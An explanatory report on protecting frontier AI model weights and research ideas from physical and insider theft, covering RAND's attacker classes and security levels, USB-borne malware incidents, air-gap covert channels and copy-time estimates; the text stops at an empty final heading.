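# Physical and device security around sensitive AI models

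## What has to be protected, and who comes near it

Physical security for an AI model means controlling who can reach the machines that hold it, and what those people carry in and out. It overlaps with cybersecurity, which mostly concerns attackers who arrive over a network, but its tools are locks, guards, searches, shielding and rules about phones. The most valuable models come from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These models run on computers in datacenters, which need cleaning, cooling and constant repair, so many people who had no part in building a model come within arm's reach of the machines that hold it.

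### Model weights and the value of a copy

A trained model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training software adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. A much shorter description, the architecture, sets out how the weights fit together. Anyone with both and suitable hardware can run the model.

Much of a lab's spending goes into producing the weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and, by RAND's account, would need only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

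A lab can monitor what its customers ask and close their accounts, but it can't do either to a thief running a stolen copy elsewhere. Anyone who has the weights can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to be able to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels. A lab also can't undo a leak. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

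The value of a stolen model depends partly on what anyone can download for free. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller the gap between free and closed models, the less a thief gains by stealing a closed one. But a thief would want the abilities that free models still lack, and if a new model has a dangerous ability of this kind, even a lead of a few months is worth guarding.

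Kimi K3 is also a public example of how large a model can be. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them at four bits, or half a byte, each. If all of them were stored that way, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), mostly because the compressed format requires scaling factors and parts of the model are stored more precisely. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

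The size of the weights helps protect them from theft over a network. RAND suggests letting an approved researcher take no more than a gigabyte a month out of the system that holds the weights. At that rate, one person would need 130 years to copy Kimi K3. Size offers very little protection against a thief in the room, because a portable drive that fits in a shirt pocket and writes a gigabyte per second could copy the whole model in 26 minutes.

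A thief may not need the whole model. Many large models, including Kimi K3, consist of hundreds of sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them work on any given token. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, though this is a cautious guess that no experiment supports. A quarter of Kimi K3 is 390 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

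### The life of one set of weights

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI datacenter's computers into four zones. The computing zone does the calculations, the storage zone keeps the data, the access zone receives users' requests, and administrators run everything from the management zone. A set of weights passes through several of these zones, and through other buildings too.

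**Training.** Training produces the weights on a cluster of thousands of accelerators, joined by fast cables so that they work as one machine. An accelerator is a chip that does the calculations for training or running a model, usually a graphics processor (GPU) or one of Google's TPUs. During training, the weights sit in memory packaged beside each chip. At this scale, Guo and Tomlinson write, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians with tools and spare parts work among the racks throughout the run. If the operator is still adding halls to the site, builders and electricians are there as well. Some operators spread a run over several sites. Microsoft, for example, links datacenters with dedicated fibre-optic cable, and the guards at either end do not see who approaches the cable in between.

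**Storage.** Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can restart after a fault. Each checkpoint contains a full set of weights, and one from late in training may be nearly as good as the finished model. These files go to storage servers, where staff also remove failed drives by hand. RAND lists forgotten checkpoints among the stray copies a security team may not know it has.

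**Serving users.** Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. A lab with many customers loads the same weights onto many servers, often in more than one building. The hardware is not unusual. For example, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page for Dell customers lists a commercial Dell server with Nvidia accelerators as compatible. Where a lab rents its space or its machines, the landlord's guards, cleaners and engineers come near them, and other tenants and their contractors may too. RAND also considers models that a customer runs on its own premises, where the lab has not chosen any of the people around the machine and may never meet them.

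**Researchers' machines.** In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected labs to move them into datacenters. Offices are less physically secure than datacenters. Cleaners work there alone at night, visitors come through, and nearly everyone carries a phone. Laptops also leave the office, and RAND describes states gaining access to devices in hotel rooms and during airport inspections. To show how much data can be lost with one machine, RAND cites a stolen laptop that held personal data on 17.5 million US veterans and serving military personnel.

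**Backups.** A backup is most useful when it is kept in another building, which has its own keyholders. Backups also tend to get less attention than the originals. RAND notes that attackers obtained Uber's user data through backup copies in a less protected part of its systems.

Server makers and other vendors send engineers to repair equipment, and the engineers bring laptops. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware (the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system). A maintenance laptop with access to that controller works below most of the lab's security software. Contractors who never touch a server can also give attackers a way in. RAND notes that the attackers who stole customer data from the US retailer Target first broke into its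 heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used that company's access to reach Target's network.

**Disposal.** Waste or recycling contractors take worn-out drives out of the building, and the data are still on them unless someone has wiped or shredded the drives. RAND cites several companies that failed to destroy the data on drives they threw out, and calls discarded storage an easy and low-risk opportunity for an attacker.

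### What encryption leaves open

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key, a short secret number, can read it. It works well for weights stored on a disk or moving through a cable. Someone who steals an encrypted drive without its key can't read the weights.

Weights are harder to protect while a model is in use. To produce each token, an accelerator multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the user's text. The result is correct only if the weights are the true ones, so the machine normally has to decrypt them first. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights per token, according to Moonshot's description on Hugging Face. At four bits each, that is about 52 gigabytes, which the chips read from memory in usable form repeatedly while the service runs. Methods exist for calculating directly on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for models of this size. Confidential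 computing, a set of hardware features that isolates data from the machine's own operator during processing, shrinks the area in which readable weights exist but does not eliminate it.

RAND concludes that encryption alone will not stop an attacker who can touch the equipment. An intruder at the machine can try to read the weights where they are already decrypted, or try to steal the decryption key. RAND gives the example of a small recorder, planted in a single visit, that captures a password the next time a legitimate user logs in.

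Some attackers can steal information from a chip without touching it. A working chip draws power, warms up and gives off radio waves and sometimes sound, all of which can vary with the calculation and leak information about it. Each of these routes is called a side channel. RAND reports that many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because side channels are slow and the weights are enormous. Keys are much easier to leak because they are so small. Suppose a side channel yields one byte per second. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long and would leak in about half a minute, while Kimi K3's weights would take nearly 50,000 years.

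The classic defense against network attacks is an air gap, meaning the protected system has no network connection to the outside world. An air gap shuts out remote attackers but shifts the risk to the things people carry across it, such as USB drives, repair laptops and replacement parts. Air gaps also fail by accident. Many classified networks run automatic tests for stray connections, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on them about 300 times a year.

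A lab could keep stored weights and perhaps a training run behind an air gap, but not a model that the public pays to use, since customers have to reach it. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a lab could keep serving a model at all under the strictest level of security.

### Four kinds of loss

RAND's study deals with theft of the weights, which are physically the bulkiest thing to steal. A thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes or more, by wire or by hand. The defences therefore control storage media by blocking USB ports, counting every drive, searching people at the exit, and supervising the destruction of old disks.

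Stealing keys and passwords involves almost no data, so a search at the exit will probably miss it. The thief may carry nothing out and instead install a keylogger, a device or program that records what people type. Attackers posing as overnight janitors did this at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. To guard against this, a lab needs regular sweeps for planted devices, distance or shielding between sensitive machines and strangers, and hardware that uses a key without ever releasing it.

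Research ideas are even harder to protect. Thiergart calls them algorithmic secrets and notes that one may amount to a couple of lines of code, yet speed up a rival's research considerably. RAND makes a similar point about the architecture, which an engineer can memorise and which many more people need to know. Searching bags doesn't stop such leaks, but it helps to hold meetings in closed rooms, keep phones away from whiteboards and tell fewer people. Governments go further, building special rooms called SCIFs for such conversations and dividing secrets among small groups. Thiergart thinks that dividing knowledge as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. If he is right, the loss of research ideas is the one labs are least likely to prevent by physical means.

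A saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the building. An attacker might cut the cooling, alter a server's firmware, tamper with training data or make the chips calculate wrongly. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which an attack on a GPU's memory substantially reduced a model's accuracy. They also describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without an error message. This makes sabotage harder to recognise, because a defective chip could also be the reason a training run goes slightly wrong.

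Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage grows as the gap between rival countries narrows, because a setback when AI begins to automate AI research could be permanent. This forecast depends on how fast such research would accelerate, but it explains why a lab might need guards even if free models caught up with its own. Defences against sabotage include inspecting parts and tools on arrival, using seals that show tampering, having a second person present during repairs, and protecting the power and cooling plant as well as the server hall.

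## RAND's attack routes and five security levels

The practice of grading a lab's security from one to five comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. The report sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 routes by which they might get closer to a model's weights, and describes five levels of security to match the classes. Many of the routes are ordinary hacking, but more than a dozen run through buildings, equipment or people.

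RAND's evidence came mostly from interviews with 32 experts (31, according to its conclusion), including 14 senior staff at frontier labs, six government specialists in information security and two specialists in insider threats. The team also searched academic papers, security reports and the press for real attacks in which each route had worked. A route with no public example stayed on the list only if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several said that such attacks had happened in secret. The list is therefore better supported than the scores RAND attached to it, which rest on opinion.

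### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, or OC, meaning the skill, people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
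| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

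For physical security, the step from OC3 to OC4 matters most. An OC4 team includes people experienced in physical operations and in recruiting informants, and a state gives it legal cover and access to intercepted communications. The leading states can run more than a hundred such operations a year.

OC3 is an awkward class because it includes both a disgruntled researcher with hardly any budget and a criminal group with a million dollars. RAND groups them because a lab would have to invest about as much to stop either one, though the measures only partly overlap.

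The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart criminal groups and insiders, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that RAND estimates are needed to reach it. It is much easier for a lab to check that it has these measures in place than to find out whether they would stop the attackers.

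### The physical and human routes

Seven of the 38 routes involve reaching equipment in person. The most direct is to walk up to the machine. RAND notes that where security is ordinary, an attacker can often do this by breaking in, impersonating a client or working for a cleaning or maintenance firm. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, depended on a mechanic who plugged in a USB device. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get him into the plant.

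An attacker can also leave a device, perhaps with the company's logo on it, for an employee to pick up. In 2008 the malware Agent.btz got into US Defense Department networks from a USB device that someone found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. Amateurs can easily afford such equipment. RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 with a hidden chip that gives a remote attacker full control of a computer.

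If the premises are secure, the attacker can wait for a laptop or phone to leave. Border officers pressed a NASA employee to let them search his work phone when he returned to the United States from Chile. In 2008, news outlets reported that someone in China was believed to have copied the contents of the US commerce secretary's laptop during an official visit.

Locks and cameras are often computers, so attackers can hack them. Researchers at the security firm F-Secure found a flaw that let them make master keys for hotels, and a group of activists gained access to the live feeds and archives of Verkada security cameras. RAND notes that a burglar with the same access could have looked for blind spots or switched the cameras off.

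Some chips have physical protection against being opened or tampered with. Attackers have defeated such protection by freezing memory, disturbing a chip's voltage or firing a laser at it. RAND thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop this expertise.

The last two physical routes are violent. In 2007 thieves overpowered the guard at a Chicago datacenter and took servers worth thousands of dollars, the site's fourth break-in within two years. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers forced their way into datacenters across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND judges that a military takeover would not be too difficult for a state. The enormous cost and likely retaliation hold states back.

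Other routes need someone nearby but not necessarily inside. One is to spy on the emissions of working equipment. The US government uses the name TEMPEST for both this spying and the defences against it. In one case, the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Wiretaps and planted microphones can collect passwords, material for blackmail or even the weights as they travel through a cable.

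RAND argues that recruiting an employee is less risky for a spy than most people assume, because the spy can lie about who they are and what they want. For example, a spy could claim to be trying to slow AI down when approaching an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast. A spy can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then extort the employee by threatening to report it. Some agencies train people before they apply for a job. Because many companies select on similar criteria, an agency can train candidates long before it chooses a lab to target. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, who passed research on chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union.

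### The feasibility scores

The experts estimated the chance that one operation from each class would succeed by each route. On RAND's scale, 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. The table starts with the routes that scored highest for criminals and insiders.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
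| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planted portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Placed employees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
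| Side channels, including emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defeating hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of these routes, the experts scored only planted devices above the minimum for amateurs. For criminals and insiders, they scored bribery and extortion as high as planted devices, and higher than walking up to a server. A lab that focused only on guards and doors would miss the routes the experts thought most likely to work.

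The scores depend heavily on the assumptions RAND gave the experts. The victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, plus any specific defence that the attack targets, such as a tamper-resistant chip. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The scores also account for the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk, which helps explain why a military takeover scores only 2 for the strongest states. Each score describes the most capable member of a class, so the 3 for direct access at OC3 may reflect an employee with a badge more than a gang of outsiders.

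RAND describes routes that score 1 as likely infeasible, but the score covers chances of success of up to one in five. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance, ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for every class below OC4 and higher above that (RAND's text counts eight). A lab that leaves these routes out of its plans because it fears only criminals is accepting a risk that the scale can't distinguish from zero.

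RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. After the first round, RAND showed them draft scores and asked for corrections, then brought experts together in workshops. This process probably removed some mistakes, but it may also have drawn people towards the draft scores, and the table doesn't show how much they still disagreed. They disagreed most about routes outside ordinary cybersecurity, including physical access, emissions and human intelligence, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The scores are therefore least certain for physical attacks by states, which are also the attacks labs have the least experience with.

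The scores support a rough ranking in which bribery is a more realistic threat than an armed raid and states have far more options than other attackers. They don't measure how often such attacks happen, or what risk remains at a lab with much better defences than SL1. If anything, RAND expects the scores to be too low. Many of its national security experts said the public never learned of the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states. The analysis also assumes a foreign attacker. A lab would be harder to protect from its own government if that government were willing to use force or legal pressure at home.

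### What each level asks of premises, devices and staff

At SL1 a lab relies mostly on ordinary cloud providers for physical security, keeping the weights mainly in their datacenters, which already have guards. Employees have their own devices and accounts and receive basic training when they join. Their screens lock after about a minute without use. RAND allows for a security team of one person.

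SL2 allows the weights only on servers, not on laptops. Only authorised people may enter the datacenter, and staff log every visitor. The office has cameras, alarms and guards, and its secure areas have badge readers. Employees shred printed work documents and learn never to plug in unknown cables or USB devices. They can report a lost laptop without blame, so that the security team can disable it remotely. The benchmark does not cover malicious insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level.

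Insiders become a central concern at SL3. Every path from a public space to the servers must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and the lab or a high-end security firm, not the landlord, must handle the guarding. Guards sweep the premises for intruders about every hour, and a more careful search for unauthorised devices takes place about once a month. Testers also try to break in. The lab disables USB ports for unapproved devices and no longer keeps weights on machines that other organisations use.

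Researchers at SL3 normally work with the weights through software that limits what they can copy. They can instead use an isolated computer in a room where security staff stop people from bringing storage devices in or out. RAND would give at most 50 people this kind of access and let at most 20 copy the weights. All employees undergo background checks, and those with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months. The lab also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

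SL4 is designed to defend against states. No one may bring phones, laptops or USB sticks into or near the area that holds the weights. Guests can never bring a phone near the network, though employees may get exceptions. People and electronic systems guard every entrance, so that even two people acting together cannot get in without further approval. The equipment needs at least its own room, out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with strangers. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and fill or remove the USB ports. Cables with limited capacity would keep the amount of data leaving the area each year below a set limit, for example 5 per cent of the size of the weights.

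At SL4, RAND models the screening of staff with direct access to the weights on the programme the US military uses to judge who is reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons. The screening includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The lab also occasionally tests employees' integrity, vets its investors and gives outside companies no access to the weights.

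At SL5, several armed guards protect the area at all times, and nobody may be alone with the system. Inspectors check every device about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection in case someone threatens them. RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive US intelligence, but does not require the government to accredit the site. It also caps the data leaving the isolated network at 50 gigabytes a month, and several people must approve each transfer. Up to 600 gigabytes could still leave in a year, which is well over a quarter of Kimi K3, so for a model of that size the reviewers matter more than the cap.

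The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed.

In principle, RAND puts a measure at the lowest level where the matching class of attacker scores above 1, but the benchmarks don't always follow this rule. For example, planted devices score 2 even for amateurs, but the first warning against unknown USB devices comes at SL2, and the lab need not block them until SL3. RAND says that the benchmarks also reflect expert advice, and that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Nobody has tested them by having an OC4 team attack an SL4 lab.

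The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Some considered limits on outgoing data an effective safeguard, while others thought they were a useless obstacle. The experts agreed more about which measures to list than about which contributed most to security, so a lab with a limited budget gets little help in choosing among the measures within a level.

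In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and estimated that some of the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take around five years to develop and introduce. Other steps, such as reducing the number of people with access and starting insider-threat programmes, were more urgent and mostly possible within about a year. The SL5 Task Force has since begun turning SL5 into detailed requirements.

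### Ideas that fit into a conversation

Some of these measures exploit the size of the weights. A second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to the research ideas behind a model. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run.

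Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others can be explained in a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A 200-word description takes up about a kilobyte and can be read aloud in a minute and a half. Kimi K3's weights are more than a billion times larger. At a gigabyte a month, stealing weights would be slow, but a thief could take hundreds of thousands of such descriptions each month. Because the descriptions are so short, a listener with the right expertise might not need to record anything, and a glimpse of a screen or a whiteboard can be enough.

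Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and a thief needs only one of these.

A stolen idea is less useful than stolen weights to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them. The idea may be more useful than the weights to a capable rival, who can use it to improve successive models. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who stole two years of algorithmic improvements could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

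The study lists 44 routes in nine categories and matches five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to the same five classes of attacker. Its evidence comes largely from 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale. The scores therefore reflect how widely the experts shared a view and are not directly comparable with the estimated chances of success from 2024.

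The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, amateurs included. In 2024, bribery by an amateur had received the lowest score. One likely reason is that insights can leak without anyone corrupting an employee, for example when a stranger listens to people talking about their work at conferences or with friends.

The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, ISL1 and ISL2 largely extend normal company practice, including sharing information only with those who need it. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, insider-risk controls and separate network segments. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated and shielded facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

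These restrictions would affect researchers' daily work more than a locked server room does, because researchers discuss the secret ideas with each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each lab decide which ideas justify them. They write that a lab could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights.

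## Phones, USB drives and other devices carried into secure rooms

A datacenter can't simply ban electronics, because technicians need laptops and spare drives for repairs, and almost everyone else arrives with a phone. These devices can bring in malicious software (malware), carry data out, or record what people say, type and show on their screens. The best-documented harm has come from USB drives.

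### Agent.btz

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) detected an unexplained signal inside a classified military network. It came from a program called Agent.btz, which was trying to contact its controllers for instructions. The program had infected one network for secret material and another for top-secret intelligence. Both were supposed to be air-gapped from the internet. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the episode from about two dozen interviews, mostly with current and former officials.

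Agent.btz was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. An infected computer put a copy on every USB drive that someone plugged in, and the drive then infected the next computer. Nobody had to open a file, because a Windows feature called autorun started programs on a drive as soon as someone connected it.

Accounts differ on how the first drive arrived. Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. According to Federal News Network, he later said that this person had been moving data from an unclassified network to a classified one. Nakashima's sources thought it likely that someone in Afghanistan had used a drive in an internet café and then in a classified machine. RAND gives another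 version, in which the drive was in a car park. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never found the one that started the outbreak.

They also disagreed about who was responsible. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk, and some of the officers who fought it doubted that a foreign government had sent it. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, put these doubts to Lynn. Lynn insisted that a foreign intelligence service was linked to the worm, but agreed that it was not a very capable threat and said this showed how badly the military needed a new strategy. If the doubters were right, the breach is still worrying, because a common worm reached top-secret networks without anyone aiming it at them.

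The NSA team wrote a program that answered Agent.btz's requests for instructions and made the worm dormant. It worked in a test the day after the team had alerted senior officials. The rest of the clean-up was much slower because staff had to isolate infected computers, take them offline and reformat their hard drives. New infections subsided in early 2009, but Shachtman reports that the whole effort took nearly 14 months. One reason was that the military didn't know what equipment it had. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month.

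In November 2008 the Defense Department banned removable media worldwide. The ban covered USB sticks and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008*, memory cards, digital cameras, handheld computers, printers and network hardware. Officers in the field objected because they used drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the full ban lasted until February 2010, when the department began to approve limited use. A lab that bans drives will probably face similar objections unless it gives staff another way to move files.

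Officials found no evidence that Agent.btz had contacted its controllers or delivered any secrets to them. Shachtman points out that the classified networks were barely connected to the internet, so the worm had almost no way to send data out. The air gap may well have prevented a leak, even though the worm got past it.

### Sabotage, espionage and an earthquake

Controls that stop data from leaving do not prevent sabotage. Stuxnet, the malware in RAND's example of the mechanic, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It carried its instructions with it, so it could do the damage without sending anything back. Malware that corrupted a training run could work the same way.

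Spies need a way to get information out of an isolated computer, and a USB drive can provide one if people keep carrying it between that computer and connected ones. In December 2025 the security firm Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a hacking group backed by North Korea, and named it Ruby Jumper. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes an attack that begins with a Windows shortcut file and goes on to install surveillance tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports six tools, five of them previously undocumented. The attackers used removable drives to infect isolated machines and to pass commands and information between them. This can happen without the knowledge of the person carrying the drive.

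In 2021 the security firm ESET reviewed the 17 publicly known sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives.

Japan's army started using eight USB drives during relief work after an earthquake in 2024, and six of them carried malware, according to internal documents seen by the newspaper Nikkei and summarised in Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026). More than 50 computers had connected to the infected drives, and nearly half of those handled classified data, such as unit movements. The army noticed the malware only in February 2025, when a soldier reported that a computer was running slowly.

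Nikkei's documents described the drives as a delivery, but the army gave a different explanation in September 2026. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) reports that a soldier had brought in the infected drive despite a ban on private drives, and that headquarters staff had then registered it as army property and skipped the virus check required at every use. Following either rule might have prevented the incident. Investigators couldn't establish where the drive came from. The defence ministry said that the malware only copied itself, and that it had found no leak and no spread to connected systems. The ministry has not confirmed Nikkei's report of a link to Chinese hackers. The army now plans to record where each drive came from.

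### Phones and watches as receivers

A phone or watch may be able to receive data from an isolated computer without a cable, through what researchers call a covert channel. Unlike a side channel, a covert channel depends on malware that deliberately sends the data through some physical effect. The attacker therefore has to infect the computer first, perhaps with a USB drive, an insider's help or a tampered part.

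Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has built many of these channels. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) describes one in which a smartwatch picks up inaudible sound from the computer's loudspeakers. The attacker must have malware on both the computer and the watch. The watch can then forward the stolen data over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile network.

Guri tested the method at distances of one to nine metres and at 5, 20 and 50 bits per second. With a laptop as the sender, the watch received the slowest signal without errors at every distance. At 50 bits per second it got an eighth of the bits wrong at six metres and failed completely at eight, but made no errors at nine. Guri suggests that echoes may explain the recovery. The test messages may also have been too short to show a clear pattern. Nearly all the error rates are multiples of one in 24, which suggests messages of only a few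 dozen bits.

Guri also estimates that the wearer's torso could weaken the signal by a factor of more than a thousand if it were between the watch and the computer, while typing noise made little difference. The results show that a watch can receive a short secret across a desk or a small room, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it would do so over a working day.

Other experiments have reached higher rates. AirHopper, which Guri and colleagues presented in 2014, sent roughly 100 to 480 bits per second by radio to a phone up to seven metres away. In 2022 Guri reported up to 1,000 bits per second over about two metres to a phone with a small added antenna. A channel that used heat sent only eight bits per hour between computers 40 centimetres apart. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the newest example, which leaks data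 from an infected computer through changes in USB power, including changes in how a phone charges. Letting staff charge phones from a protected computer would leave this channel open even if they transferred no files.

The simplest defence against SmartAttack is to remove loudspeakers from the protected computers. Most servers have none, so the experiment is more relevant to researchers' workstations. Guri also considers banning watches, which is hard to enforce, and jamming the sound, which can disturb medical and industrial sensors.

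### How long a copy takes

Copying time is the size of the data divided by the rate of the channel. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it at 1,000 bits per second, the fastest rate in the experiments above, would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 254 years. The last column of the table is for a fast pocket drive.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 5 bits per second | At 50 bits per second | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 gigabyte per second |
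|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 256 bits | 51 seconds | 5 seconds | A quarter of a second | Under a microsecond |
| 200-word description of an idea | 8,000 bits | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes | 8 seconds | A microsecond |
| Screenshot of one megabyte | 8 million bits | 19 days | 44 hours | 2.2 hours | A millisecond |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion bits | 51,000 years | 5,100 years | 254 years | 17 minutes |

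These times assume a channel that never fails and carries only the stolen data, so real transfers would take longer. No plausible improvement would make the channel fast enough to be a practical way to steal the weights. Even a hundred channels, each sending 1,000 bits per second in parallel without interference, would need two and a half years.

The devices that threaten weights are therefore those with plenty of storage and a fast connection, mainly portable drives and laptops. A phone is also a threat if someone can plug it in. Some phones transfer at most 480 million bits per second over a cable, but at that rate a terabyte still takes less than five hours. Someone who carries a full one-terabyte drive out of the building once a week moves data at an average of 13 million bits per second, 13,000 times the fastest rate in the table's slow columns.

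Keys and passwords are small enough to leak through any of the slow channels, except perhaps heat. A stolen key is useful only to someone who can also get at what it unlocks, such as a backup drive a contractor failed to destroy. Where such copies might exist, a smartwatch next to an isolated workstation is a real concern.

Conversations are even easier to steal, because a microphone can record them without malware on any protected computer. Compressed speech takes up about 10,000 bits per second, so eight hours of it fit into 36 megabytes, which a watch can easily store until its wearer goes home. Cameras can capture screens and whiteboards in the same way. One photograph can instantly record 5,000 characters of code, which would take 13 minutes to send over a channel of 50 bits per second. Blocking USB ports therefore does little to protect meeting rooms and researchers' desks, and phones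 have to stay outside.

### Glasses, keyboards, adapters and repair laptops

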